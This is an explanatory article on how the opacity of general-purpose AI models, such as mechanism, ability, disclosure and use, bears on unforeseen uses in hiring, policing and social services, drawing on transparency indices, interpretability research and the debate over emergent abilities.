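# Opacity of general-purpose AI models and unintended consequences in employment, policing and social services

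## General-purpose AI models and the people their outputs affect

A general-purpose AI model is one that a developer trains on broad data, not for a single task, and that other people can direct to many tasks through instructions or further training. The best-known models work mainly with text and power assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. A model that drafts wedding speeches can also sort job applicants, turn audio from a police officer's body camera into a written report, or summarize years of a social worker's case notes in a page. In the last three uses, the output affects people who did not use the model themselves and may not know that anyone did.

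These models have several names. "Foundation model" comes from *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), by Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models, which chose the word "foundation" because the models are central but incomplete. Other organisations build on them, and whatever they build inherits the models' defects. The European Union's AI Act uses the term "general-purpose" and defines these models by their ability to do a wide range of distinct tasks competently, however their makers put them on the market.

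### How a model comes to do tasks nobody trained it for

Training begins with an enormous amount of text, much of it from the internet. The developer's software hides a word in a passage and has the model assign a probability to every word that might fill the gap. In most chat models, the hidden word is always the next one. The software then computes a penalty, usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the correct word. The penalty is about 0.7 if that probability was one half and about 4.6 if it was one in a hundred. An algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it turns input into output, to make the penalty slightly smaller, and the software moves on to the next gap. This stage, called pre-training, runs through billions or trillions of examples and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months,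 according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than a hundred independent experts.

General-purpose models learn by predicting text, and nobody has to label that text because it already contains the answers. Researchers call this self-supervision, and Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, treat it as perhaps the most distinctive feature of these models. Predicting arbitrary text well takes more than grammar. A model is better at completing a sentence about an overdrawn account, or about an appeal against a conviction, if it has picked up some regularities of banking and of law. Training leaves the model with an internal representation of words and their relations, which, according to Wang and colleagues, lets it attempt tasks for which it had no specific training. They leave open whether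 the representation amounts to meaning.

A general-purpose model can be made into a hiring tool with a prompt alone, without anyone collecting hiring records or defining a good hire. If the prompt contains a job advertisement, a CV and the words "Suitability for this post, out of ten:", the most likely continuation is a number, whether or not that number reflects anything about the applicant.

After pre-training, a model only continues text, so developers train it further. They show it examples of good answers (supervised fine-tuning) and reward outputs that people prefer or that a program can check as correct (reinforcement learning). Then they add software around the model, such as a chat window, filters that block some requests, and web access. Other companies use the model through an interface that lets their programs send it text and receive replies. They can also adapt it by giving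 it standing instructions or fine-tuning it on their own examples. Wang and colleagues point out that a company can do this without knowing how the developer built the model, and that the developer may not know that the company is doing it or why.

Building a general-purpose model into a product with one purpose does not always limit the model to that purpose. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) describes AI Dungeon, a fantasy role-playing game that ran on OpenAI's GPT-3. With the right inputs, players could get the game to discuss any topic they liked.

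### Systems with one task

Building a task-specific system starts with a question. In the slides *Consequential decision making and general-purpose AI*, Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, gave Colorado's legislators the example of asking how likely a child is to be in foster care two years after the first report about the family. A developer then gathers past cases, each with facts about the family and a label that records what happened. The developer trains the system on most of the cases and holds back the rest.

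The developer can calculate an error rate from the held-back cases. Suppose that in 900 of 1,000 cases the child stayed out of foster care, and the system wrongly predicted placement for 180 of those 900. Its false positive rate, the share of people without the trait whom the system classifies as having it, is then 20%. Anyone with the same cases can repeat the count, or do it separately for rich and poor families. A general-purpose model also has a score from training, but that score measures how well the model predicts words, not how often it would misjudge a family.

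Having one task also limits what people can do with the system. *Effective AI regulation requires understanding general-purpose AI*, a January 2024 commentary from Brookings, a research institute in Washington, uses the example of a lending model. The model takes a fixed set of facts about an applicant and predicts whether the applicant will repay. It is hard to see how anyone could use it to get medical advice or draft an email.

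Venkatasubramanian also compares the size of COMPAS, a tool that scores American defendants' risk of reoffending, with that of GPT-3. COMPAS has 137 parameters, according to the slides, and GPT-3 has 175 billion. The comparison is loose, because the 137 are facts entered into the tool and the 175 billion are weights learned in training. Still, a caseworker can understand what a postcode or a count of past check-ins stands for and can object that it should not matter, whereas nobody can raise that kind of objection to a single weight in a language model.

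The distinction between general-purpose and task-specific systems depends on how a system was built, and it becomes less clear in use. An employer can use a general-purpose model for only one fixed task. Wang and colleagues still class such a model as general-purpose, even after fine-tuning, but the employer can collect past cases and count errors as the builder of a task-specific system would.

### One job application

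Four parties matter when a general-purpose model contributes to a decision. The developer trains the model, a vendor builds a product on it, the deployer uses the model or the product in its own work, and the affected person is subject to the decision. Not everyone uses these terms. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (Raman, Shen and colleagues, 2025) uses only "providers" and "deployers", and counts any company that builds a model into an application as a deployer, which includes most vendors. One organisation can also hold two roles, as when a developer uses its own model to screen its job applicants.

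In an invented case, a woman applies to be a payroll clerk at a chain of garden centres. Her CV has a two-year gap from when she was nursing her father. The chain uses recruitment software from a vendor with several hundred customers. The software sends each CV to a developer's model with the vendor's instructions to summarise the candidate in eighty words, score the candidate out of ten against the advertisement, and give more weight to recent experience. The chain's personnel manager has added a line about knowing the current payroll rules and has set the software to show only candidates who score seven or more. The model gives her a six, so the software doesn't show her to the manager, and she receives a polite rejection email.

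The developer knows what text went into training and how the model performed on internal tests. It may also hold logs of what passes through its interface, and the Brookings commentary argues that these logs make the companies selling access better placed than anyone to report how people use the models. But the developer does not know that the chain set the cutoff at seven, or whether the people the chain hired did their jobs well. Developers also disclose little of what they know. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on how much they disclose and found an average of about 40 points out of 100, down from 58 a year earlier. The companies disclosed least about their training data, their computing power, and the use and effects of their models after release.

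The vendor knows its own instructions but little about the model that receives them or the setting in which the employer uses the product. Sharma and Molamohammadi (2026), in *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution*, reviewed research and law on hiring tools and concluded that vendors work with limited data and cannot see how their products are used in employers' settings. The employer knows the job, the cut-off and whom it hired. It cannot inspect the vendor's software and often gets only a high-level summary of it, though the law generally holds the employer accountable for the hiring decision. The applicant knows the reason for the gap, the one fact that might have changed the outcome, but she cannot see the scoring method or the cut-off. Sharma and Molamohammadi note that some candidates do not know that automated screening exists.

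Her application failed because of the combination of the vendor's preference for recent experience, the manager's extra line and the cut-off of seven, each of which may look reasonable to the person who chose it. *Position is Power* (2025), a study of the standing instructions that companies give to language models, describes the same difficulty in general terms, saying that each organisation in the chain can add instructions that alter the model's behaviour but sees only its own. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) adds that suppliers tend not to share what they know about risks, most likely for commercial reasons, and that some risks arise from how the parts interact and stay hidden until someone uses the whole system.

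Sharma and Molamohammadi go further and say that even if all the parties cooperated, none would see enough to audit the whole system. That seems too strong for a case this simple. If the vendor and the chain pooled their instructions and settings, they could rerun her CV with one thing changed at a time and compare the scores, without understanding the model's internals. The main obstacles are contracts, trade secrets and the fact that it is nobody's job to ask.

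Some of this was true before general-purpose models. Sharma and Molamohammadi write about hiring tools of every kind, many of them assembled from several vendors' parts. General-purpose models put more distance between the original developer and the final use. The developer of a task-specific system usually knows the final use and often works on it with the customer. Wang and colleagues think the developer of a general-purpose model will find many of the final uses hard or impossible to foresee. Outsiders also have trouble tracing who supplies whom. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) searched more than 13,000 public documents and found about 9,700 organisations involved in developing or deploying AI. Private deals do not appear in such documents, so the map leaves out an unknown number of supply relationships.

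### Three earlier scandals

Public worry about automated decisions owes a good deal to three affairs that had nothing to do with general-purpose models.

COMPAS became notorious after the news organisation ProPublica analysed its scores for defendants in Broward County, Florida. Among people who did not reoffend, the tool had wrongly marked 45% of Black defendants as likely to reoffend, compared with 24% of white defendants, according to Ganguli and colleagues.

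In the Dutch childcare benefits affair, the tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud and demanded their benefits back, in some cases after a risk-scoring system had selected their applications for checking. The Dutch government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which began in 2015, claimed debts from welfare recipients largely by averaging their annual income across fortnights and treating the average as what they had earned in each one. A Royal Commission found the scheme "neither fair nor legal", and the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* puts the number of victims at more than 500,000. The scheme had cost the government more than A$2.4 billion by June 2026, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement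 approved* (2026).

COMPAS and the Dutch system were task-specific, and Robodebt's averaging was plain arithmetic. They were typical of their time. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* observes that tools for predicting crime or child maltreatment mostly rely on decades-old statistical methods. The three affairs therefore show what is at stake when an automated judgement about a person is wrong, but they are not evidence about general-purpose models. Robodebt also shows why opacity should not be blamed too readily, since anyone could understand the rule. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recorded that public criticism was heavy by the end of 2016, but the government kept using averaging until November 2019.

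### The argument in four premises

One experiment connects the old scandals to the new models. Ganguli and colleagues think nobody should use a language model to predict reoffending, but they tried it to make a point. They gave models of increasing size short descriptions of the Broward County defendants, along with a few example cases with known outcomes, and asked who would reoffend. The largest model was right 63% of the time, compared with 66% for COMPAS. When the descriptions mentioned race, the model's false positive rate was 2.21 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones, a wider gap than COMPAS's 1.92. No one had set out to train a crime predictor. Ganguli and colleagues conclude that whole areas of a model's competence may stay unknown until someone happens to supply the right input. They found this one by thinking of the task and trying it, without looking inside the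 model.

The case for worrying about opacity in hiring, policing and social services rests on four premises, each dependent on the one before. If any premise is false, the argument fails, even where people have been harmed. The harm must then have another cause, such as the models' generality, the distance between developer and user, or carelessness.

1. General-purpose models are opaque: their developers cannot read from the internals what a model can do or why it produced a given output.
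2. This opacity keeps developers from foreseeing some of the uses to which people put the models. It is not enough that developers fail to foresee them; the opacity has to be the reason.
3. Some of the unforeseen uses fall in decisions about jobs, policing and social services.
4. Harm follows in those decisions that someone would otherwise have prevented, for instance by testing the model for that use, warning deployers against it or blocking it.

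## What it means for a general-purpose model to be opaque

The first premise covers two gaps in knowledge: what a model can do and why it produced a given output. People who call AI a black box often mean something else. They may mean that a company keeps its training data secret, or that nobody can say which employers use a model to reject applicants. A court order might give outsiders access to the company's files, but access would not explain the billions of weights in them. *Sources of Opacity in Computer Systems* (Mann, Crook et al., 2023) argues that, in general, the best way to make a system transparent depends on where its opacity comes from.

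### Opaque to whom, and about what

Discussions of opacity usually start from three sources that the sociologist Jenna Burrell described in 2016. A company or government may keep a system secret. The people who want to understand it may lack the technical training. The third source is the scale of the mathematics. A system that learns by adjusting a great many numbers at once does not store its results as reasons a person could follow. Journalists can fight secrecy, and education can help with the lack of training, but even experts with full access cannot follow mathematics on this scale.

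Philosophers of science encountered the problem earlier, in computer simulations. Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, calls a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements, roughly those that bear on whether to trust its result. The process is *essentially* opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible to know all of these elements.

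Under this definition, a model is opaque only relative to a particular person. The definition also sets a very demanding standard for transparency, since not knowing one relevant element is enough to make a process opaque. By that standard, most office procedures are opaque to most people in the office. Humphreys allows for weaker, partial versions, which are more useful in practice. Which elements are relevant also depends on the person. For the rejected payroll clerk, they include the cut-off of seven, which an engineer studying the model's weights could ignore.

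Alvarado (2021), in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, objects that such accounts attribute opacity to the limits of the investigator. He argues that some opacity in simulations and machine learning does not come from those limits. If he is right, cleverer or better-trained investigators would not remove that opacity.

Creel's *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* distinguishes three kinds of transparency. Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm, structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries it out, and run transparency is knowledge of the program as it ran on one occasion, with its actual hardware and data. A person can have any one of these without the others. Creel considers only the opacity that remains for skilled people who have access, and leaves out opacity caused by secrecy or lack of training.

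Her scheme helps with neural networks, which involve two algorithms. The first is the learning algorithm, which hides a word, computes the penalty for the model's guess, and adjusts the weights. Developers know this algorithm because they wrote it. The second is the procedure that the trained weights carry out, which developers do not know, at least not in a form they could state. Even with a small network, they could trace every artificial neuron's response to an input and still be unsure how much each one contributed to the output.

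Run transparency matters when the fault is in the data. Creel's example is a score for the risk of reoffending that counts earlier arrests. If police arrest one group more often for the same conduct, the score will overstate that group's risk, and reading the algorithm or the code will not reveal this. Run transparency matters even more for general-purpose models, because much of what developers used to write in code is now given to the model as input. For example, the instruction to favour recent experience, which helped get the payroll clerk's application rejected, is not in the developer's code.

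Four kinds of opacity follow from all this, each relative to somebody who needs to know:

- **Opacity of mechanism:** the person cannot find out why the model produced a given output.
- **Opacity of ability:** the person cannot find out what the model can do, or how well.
- **Opacity of disclosure:** the developer knows something about the model and does not tell the person.
- **Opacity of use:** the person cannot find out who is using the model, or for what.

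The payroll clerk's case could involve all four kinds of opacity. Nobody can tell from the model's weights why she got a six, and nobody has checked whether high scorers make good payroll clerks. The developer may have tested the model on CVs without publishing the results. It also doesn't know about the garden centres.

Much of the opacity of older systems comes from secrecy and the scale of their mathematics. General-purpose models also make it much harder to know what a system can do and how it is being used. Relins and Birks (2026) explain why in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, a paper on AI in policing. The people who build a task-specific system learn roughly what it can do, because they have to count its errors. The work is also slow and expensive, which keeps the number of systems small enough for regulators and auditors to follow. An organisation can put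 a general-purpose model to work with only a prompt, without measuring its performance or employing anyone who knows how to.

### Varying the input

Task-specific systems are also often hard to explain, but a developer can choose a type of system simple enough to read, or can vary the inputs to see how the output changes, without examining the internals. Computer scientists call the second approach feature attribution. A feature is one item of input, such as a child's age.

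One well-known method is LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, which Creel describes in a medical setting, where doctors distrusted diagnostic systems that gave no reasons. Applied to a tool that predicts foster-care placement, it would go like this. The tool gives a family a 40% risk. LIME makes many slightly altered copies of the family's record, one with fewer earlier reports, another with an older child, and runs each through the tool. It then fits a simple equation to the results, giving most weight to the copies closest to the real record:

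risk ≈ w₀ + w₁ × (earlier reports) + w₂ × (child's age) + …

The fitted numbers w₁, w₂ and so on are the explanation. If w₁ is 0.06, each earlier report adds about six percentage points to the score for families like this one. The equation holds only for records close to this one, and it shows which factors change the score but not why training gave them that effect. A caseworker can still dispute it, and a developer can use it to discover that the tool relies on something absurd before the tool is used on real families.

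The method depends on having a fixed list of features, being able to change one while the rest still make sense, and having a number to watch. A CV has no such list, so the software has to make one, usually from the words. But the payroll clerk's two-year gap is the time between the end of one job and the start of the next, so deleting either date removes information without removing the gap. There are also far more combinations to test. Keeping or dropping each field in a 20-field form gives about a million versions, while doing the same with each word in a 600-word CV gives roughly 4 followed by 180 zeros. Software can try a sample of these, but most will be broken text that no applicant would send, and a model's response to such text is a poor guide to its response to a real CV.

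The output causes more trouble because the eighty-word summary, unlike a score out of ten, is not a number that can be tracked. Changing one line of the CV may reword the whole summary, and somebody then has to decide which differences count, such as whether "limited recent experience" and "some recent experience" express different judgements. Each way of measuring the difference yields its own explanation. The software could instead track the probability of one word, but that would explain the word and not the judgement. If the summary leaves out her bookkeeping certificate, there is no word to explain. Many services also choose partly at random among likely words, so an unchanged CV can produce two different summaries.

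The explanations for individual CVs also can't be combined into a picture of the whole model, because CVs don't all have the same fields. Every family's record does have the same fields, so a developer can average the fitted numbers over thousands of families to get a picture of the whole tool.

Relins and Birks conclude that general-purpose models are fundamentally beyond the reach of these techniques. That seems about right for summaries and reports, but it goes too far for scores, because the vendor can still run the CV repeatedly with and without the gap and compare the average scores. This test requires somebody to suspect first that the gap affects the score, whereas attribution on a fixed form checks every field. Asking the model for its reasons would be easier, but the answer is also generated text and may not match what produced the score.

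### Looking inside

Interpretability research tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal computations. As a model processes text, each layer of its network produces a long list of numbers called activations. Most of these numbers respond to several unrelated things, and an idea is usually spread across many of them, which makes the numbers hard to interpret.

A common way to untangle them is to train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, on the activations. This network has to rebuild each list of activations, a, as a weighted sum of patterns from a large dictionary:

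a ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Each d is a pattern, and each f is how strongly that pattern is present. Training penalises the network for inaccurate reconstructions of a and for using many patterns at once, so nearly all the f values are zero for any one passage. These penalties lead many patterns to correspond to something recognisable. Researchers identify what a pattern responds to by reading the passages that activate it most. They also call these patterns features, but they are unrelated to the fields on a form.

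A plausible label is weak evidence by itself, so researchers also strengthen or suppress a feature while the model is running and check whether the output changes in the way the label implies. In 2024 a team at Anthropic, the developer of Claude, found a feature in one of its models that responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in English and other languages, and to photographs of it. When the team raised the feature far above its normal level, the model began to describe itself as the bridge. In 2025 Anthropic researchers traced how features affect one another from layer to layer. Given a prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas, a model activated features for Texas before answering "Austin". When the researchers replaced those features with ones for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

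Varying the input cannot reveal an intermediate step like that one. In a hiring tool, a researcher could look for a feature that responds to time spent caring for relatives, suppress it and see whether the payroll clerk's score goes up. But in the 2025 work, researchers got a satisfying account for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even a good account covered only part of the computation. Analysing a prompt of a few dozen words took hours of human effort, and a CV with a job advertisement and two sets of instructions is many times longer. Because the dictionary of features is incomplete, a model may also respond to ethnicity in some way that researchers missed, even if they find no feature for it.

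Relins and Birks, writing in July 2026, describe the explanation of general-purpose models as an experimental research programme and not yet a means of assurance. The interpretability research they cite dates from 2022 to 2024, so their assessment is weak evidence of what laboratories could do by July 2026. Their argument about access is stronger, because a police force that uses a company's private model through an online interface cannot see the model's activations, however good the methods become. But five of the 13 developers that Wan and colleagues scored in the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index publish the weights of their flagship models, and a force with the staff and hardware could study one of those.

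### What developers disclose

The Index is the best available measure of opacity of disclosure. It scores developers on 100 yes-or-no indicators: 34 on the data, labour and computing power that went into the model, 30 on the model and its release, and 36 on what happens after release. Wan and colleagues contacted 23 companies, and seven sent in reports on themselves. The team compiled reports on six more from public documents, with some help from an AI agent. Two people scored every indicator separately and agreed 89% of the time. The companies could then dispute their scores, and the resulting corrections and new disclosures raised the scores by almost ten points on average.

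IBM scored 95, the highest in the Index's history, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. This gap suggests that much of the secrecy is a choice. The top three developers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to other businesses. Wan and colleagues think such companies disclose more because their customers take on the model's risks and ask harder questions.

Developers did best on the indicators for what happens after release, averaging 17.8 out of 36, but their scores varied by topic. All 13 publish lists of permitted and prohibited uses. They averaged 25% on usage data, such as how much people use a model and for what kinds of task, and 29% on impact, which covers the products built on the model and the businesses and governments that use it. No developer gave detailed figures for how much its flagship model is used. A job applicant can therefore look up what a developer forbids employers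 to do, but is unlikely to learn whether any employer does it.

Developers sometimes fail to disclose information because they don't have it. IBM and Writer said that they lack information from deployers about how much people use their models and for what. A developer cannot fix this opacity of use by being more candid. The Index does not cleanly separate missing information from withheld information, because a developer can earn a point by stating that it lacks a piece of information and naming the party that has it.

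Disclosure also affects how well outsiders can judge what a model can do. Twelve of the 13 developers published tests of their models' abilities, but only two released the code and prompts others would need to repeat them. None reported how much the test questions overlapped with the training data, and a model trained on the answers can score well on a skill it lacks. Only four evaluated their model's risks before release and published the results with the model.

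The fall in the average score since the 2024 edition is hard to interpret because Wan and colleagues kept only nine indicators unchanged and made several of the others stricter. The rise in the average for downstream impact, from 15% in 2024 to 29% in 2025, does not show that developers have become more open, because only one of the current impact indicators comes from the earlier editions. There is better evidence of a real decline in transparency. AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power and energy used for its model in 2024 but not in 2025, and Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that the share of contacted companies agreeing to submit a report fell from 74% to 30%.

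The 2025 edition, published that December, is still the latest. *What Carries Forward?* (2026) audited what developers disclose about pre-training in 41 model entries, using 24 indicators from that edition. It searched for documents up to late August 2026. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) also found "systemic opacity in key areas" and listed downstream impacts among the gaps, but this is not independent confirmation because Rishi Bommasani helps to lead the Index.

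The Index measures what developers disclose publicly. A large customer may learn more under contract, but a small one probably will not. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark of language models for Germany's public sector, points out that poor documentation shifts the work of assessing risk from the developer to the institution that adopts the model. A town council that wants to use a model to summarise case notes then has to find the model's weaknesses itself.

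### Two imaginary models

Suppose interpretability succeeds completely, so that a developer can explain every output of its model step by step, and it publishes the explanations. It then sells copies to anyone who pays, keeps no logs and never learns who the buyers are. There is no longer any opacity of mechanism or disclosure, but opacity of use is total. The developer can work out that the model will score CVs if asked, and can warn buyers that it gives lower scores to applicants with career gaps, but it cannot know what cut-off score any buyer sets.

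Some opacity of ability would also remain. A complete account of the model would explain why the payroll clerk got a six, but not whether six was the right score, which depends on how well she would have done the job at the garden centres. To find out whether the scores predict good work, someone would have to compare them with the records of people the chain had hired.

Suppose instead that a council's social services department receives thousands of letters and sorts them between housing, benefits and child protection using a general-purpose model that nobody can explain. The council runs a frozen copy of the model on its own computers, and the software around it accepts only letters and returns only the name of a department. Staff tested the model on 5,000 past letters that they had sorted themselves. It sent 100 to the wrong department, an error rate of 2%, with a 95% margin of about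 0.4 percentage points either way. Staff also checked the error rate separately for letters in poor English.

The council cannot see how the model works, yet it knows what it most needs to know. Relins and Birks would disagree, because they hold that a system built on a general-purpose model remains general-purpose however narrowly it is packaged, and that the usual assurances therefore do not apply. Their main reason is that open-ended text has no agreed standard of correctness. A choice among three departments does have one, so the objection is much weaker here. Their warning that a test describes only one version of a model is more convincing. If the council used a developer's online service and the developer updated the model, the 2% figure would describe only the old version.

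The lack of an explanation still causes problems. If the government introduces a new benefit next year, the model may send letters about it to the wrong department, and the council could not predict this from the old test. It might be able to if it knew what the model responds to. The council also cannot tell a man whose letter went to the wrong department why it went there. He may not mind if the letter arrives a day late, but if the same model decided his claim for benefits, he would want a reason, and the council could not get one from the error rate.

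## Whether opacity is why developers miss some uses

The second premise is that opacity keeps developers from foreseeing some uses of their models. Ganguli and colleagues, who worked at the developer Anthropic, first stated this idea in full in June 2022. They argued that a developer can predict how much better a larger model will be overall, but not which abilities it will have, what people will ask of it or how it will reply. The predictable gain makes a larger model look like a safe investment, so developers have strong reasons to build and release models without knowing everything the models can do.

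### Predictable overall, unpredictable in detail

The overall measure is a model's loss, the average penalty for its predictions on text it has not seen before. Loss falls so regularly as models grow that researchers describe it with formulas called scaling laws. The most widely used one, as Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) explain in *Small-Scale Experiments*, has this form:

L = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

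N is the number of weights (parameters), D is the amount of training text, and E is the loss that would remain no matter how large N and D became. A developer trains a series of small models, finds the constants that fit their losses, and uses the formula to estimate the loss of a much larger model before paying to train it. Lourie and colleagues found that the estimate is accurate only if the developer first tunes the small models by trying hundreds of settings.

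Nobody can tell from the loss which particular abilities a model has, because the loss is an average over every kind of text. Suppose that one word in a million is the answer to a sum. If a smaller model gives the right answers a probability of one in a hundred and a larger model is nearly certain of them, the loss on those words drops from about 4.6 to almost nothing. The average loss drops by less than 0.000005, too little to notice on a graph. Ganguli and colleagues compare this to the weather, where a season's average is easier to predict than any one day.

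Their clearest example is addition. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1% of three-digit sums right. A version with 13 billion got 8%, and the full model, with 175 billion, got 80%. Scores jumped similarly for Gopher, a DeepMind model, on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. Every version with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored below 30%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, while the version with 280 billion scored 60%.

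### The recidivism experiment

The recidivism experiment tested a different part of the thesis, that an ability can go unnoticed until someone supplies the right input. Ganguli and colleagues used ProPublica's data on more than 7,000 Broward County defendants and took their prompts from a study in which people with little or no experience of criminal justice read short descriptions of defendants and predicted who would reoffend. Those predictions had about as much error and racial bias as COMPAS's.

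Each description gave the defendant's sex, age, charge, earlier convictions and juvenile record, and ended with the question "Do you think this person will commit another crime within 2 years?" A second version also gave the defendant's race. Before each description, the researchers placed 50 other randomly chosen descriptions with the correct answers. They compared the probabilities the model gave to "Yes" and "No" as the next word. For example, if "Yes" had a probability of 0.3 and "No" had 0.2, the model's estimate of the chance that the person would reoffend was 0.3 ÷ 0.5, or 60%.

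The largest model, with 52 billion parameters, was almost as accurate as COMPAS. Including race did not significantly change its accuracy, but it did change whom its errors affected.

| Predictor | False positive rate, Black defendants | False positive rate, white defendants | First rate ÷ second | Ratio in the paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model, race included | 30% | 12.6% | 2.38 | 2.21 |
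| Language model, race left out | not given | not given | – | 1.5 |
| COMPAS | 45% | 24% | 1.88 | 1.92 |

When the prompt included race, the model wrongly predicted a new crime for 300 of every 1,000 Black defendants who did not reoffend, compared with 126 of every 1,000 white defendants who did not reoffend. This error was about 2.4 times as common for Black defendants.

The printed rates do not give 2.21. Rounding could explain the small mismatch in the COMPAS row but not this larger one, and the paper's appendix on the experiment describes the method but does not list the rates. The cause may be a single misprinted digit, since a white rate of 13.6% would give 2.21, but that is a guess. The gap is wider than COMPAS's on either figure.

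The ratio can be misleading on its own. The model's false positive rates were lower than COMPAS's for both groups, but its accuracy was also slightly lower, so it probably missed more people who reoffended. Ganguli and colleagues warn that no single system can satisfy all of the many measures of fairness, and that the dataset contains errors.

The experiment is good evidence that a model can have an ability its developer neither trained it for nor looked for. It is weaker evidence that the model's opacity had hidden the ability. Each prompt held 50 worked examples, so some of the skill may have come from the prompt, and Ganguli and colleagues think some of the bias did. Untrained people had already managed the task from the same descriptions, so it was reasonable to expect that a model trained on human writing would too. The results also changed smoothly as the models grew, without the sudden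 jump seen in tests of addition.

No one was known to be using a language model for this task, either. Ganguli and colleagues chose it partly because people did not typically use language models for it, at least not yet. They found an unexpected ability, whereas the second premise is about unexpected uses.

### Whether abilities appear suddenly

Sudden gains like the one in addition seem to support the premise, because even a careful developer could miss an ability that appears without warning. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. The paper lists 137 examples.

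Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that the leaps come from the way researchers mark the answers. A sum usually counts as correct only if every digit is right. If each of L digits is right with probability p, independently of the others, then

accuracy ≈ pᴸ

Suppose the answers have three digits and p, the chance of getting each digit right, rises from 20% to 43% to 93% as the model grows. Accuracy then rises from 0.8% to 8% to 80%, the pattern Ganguli and colleagues reported for GPT-3. The average number of wrong digits in the same answers falls from 2.4 to 1.7 to 0.2, which looks like steady progress.

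Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo tested the idea on arithmetic with GPT-3 models of different sizes. When they gave partial credit, performance improved smoothly with model size, and when they set many more questions, even the smallest models did better than chance. They also found that more than 92% of the sudden abilities reported on BIG-Bench, a large public collection of tests, appeared under just two marking methods, both all-or-nothing.

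Whether models gain abilities suddenly is still disputed (*Agentic Large Language Models*, 2026). Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, object that partial credit can reward nonsense. For example, a model that answers 2,724 when the sum is 9,724 has only one digit wrong but is out by 7,000. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained models of three sizes and found that sudden gains on multiple-choice exams persisted under smoother measures. The gains came once the loss fell below a certain level. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) also reports abrupt changes, in several continuous measures at once.

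Other results support Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo. Berti and colleagues report that Sun and Wang analysed two snapshots of a public leaderboard, one with 1,186 models and the other with 4,569, and found no sharp transition on any of the twelve benchmarks.

An experiment by Zhao and others, also described by Berti and colleagues, suggests how both sides could be partly right. The researchers trained at least 200 small models at each size, from different random starting points. Near the critical size, the models fell into two groups, one that had learned the task and one that had not, and the share that had learned it rose smoothly with size. A developer who can afford to train only one large model might therefore learn only the probability that it will have an ability, even from a perfect forecast.

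Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, doubt that test scores can show whether an ability is emergent. As Berti and colleagues summarise their view, an ability is emergent only if a simpler mechanism that explains the new behaviour has formed inside the model. On that definition, researchers cannot decide which abilities are emergent if the model's mechanisms are opaque to them.

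The dispute over whether developers can predict a large model's abilities from smaller ones matters less than its prominence suggests. The main reason is that by the time an employer is using the model, the developer has finished training it and can test it directly, within the limits of any test. Also, if Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo are right, developers can predict an ability only on a task that somebody has already chosen and scored finely enough. Partial credit is of little use to a deployer, since a payroll total with one wrong digit is still wrong.

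The legal scholar Noam Kolt notes in *Algorithmic Black Swans* (2024) that people observe only the abilities they test for. Even an ability that grew slowly and predictably will go unnoticed if nobody thinks to test for it.

### Forecasting abilities before release

Research since 2025 indicates that developers are best at forecasting a model's general ability. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's loss figures and proposed loss as a common measure for comparing developers' models, as Mowshowitz (2026) recounts in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss is excellent for forecasting a model's strength after pre-training but does not capture what the model gains from reinforcement learning.

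The difference can be large. According to Kaplan's figures, three versions of Claude Sonnet with nearly the same loss scored 130, 133 and 140 on an index of general ability. Of two OpenAI models, GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137, while o3 scored 149.

Forecasters can extrapolate such an index, but its trend may change. Epoch AI, a research group, found that the top score on its index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models (models trained to work through a problem before answering) came out in September 2024. The top score among other models rose by 6 points a year. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found that the overall trend sped up by 90% in April 2024, so a forecast based on earlier figures would have been too low.

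Particular abilities are harder to forecast. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tests from an earlier study and found that scores improved smoothly and predictably with loss on only 18 of them (39%). On the rest, scores jumped, fell, rose and then fell, or followed no clear trend. Changes in the set-up also affected the results. For example, scores on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, followed an irregular trend in one study and a clean one in another that asked the questions slightly differently. Lourie, Hu and Cho acknowledge that better methods may overcome some of these difficulties.

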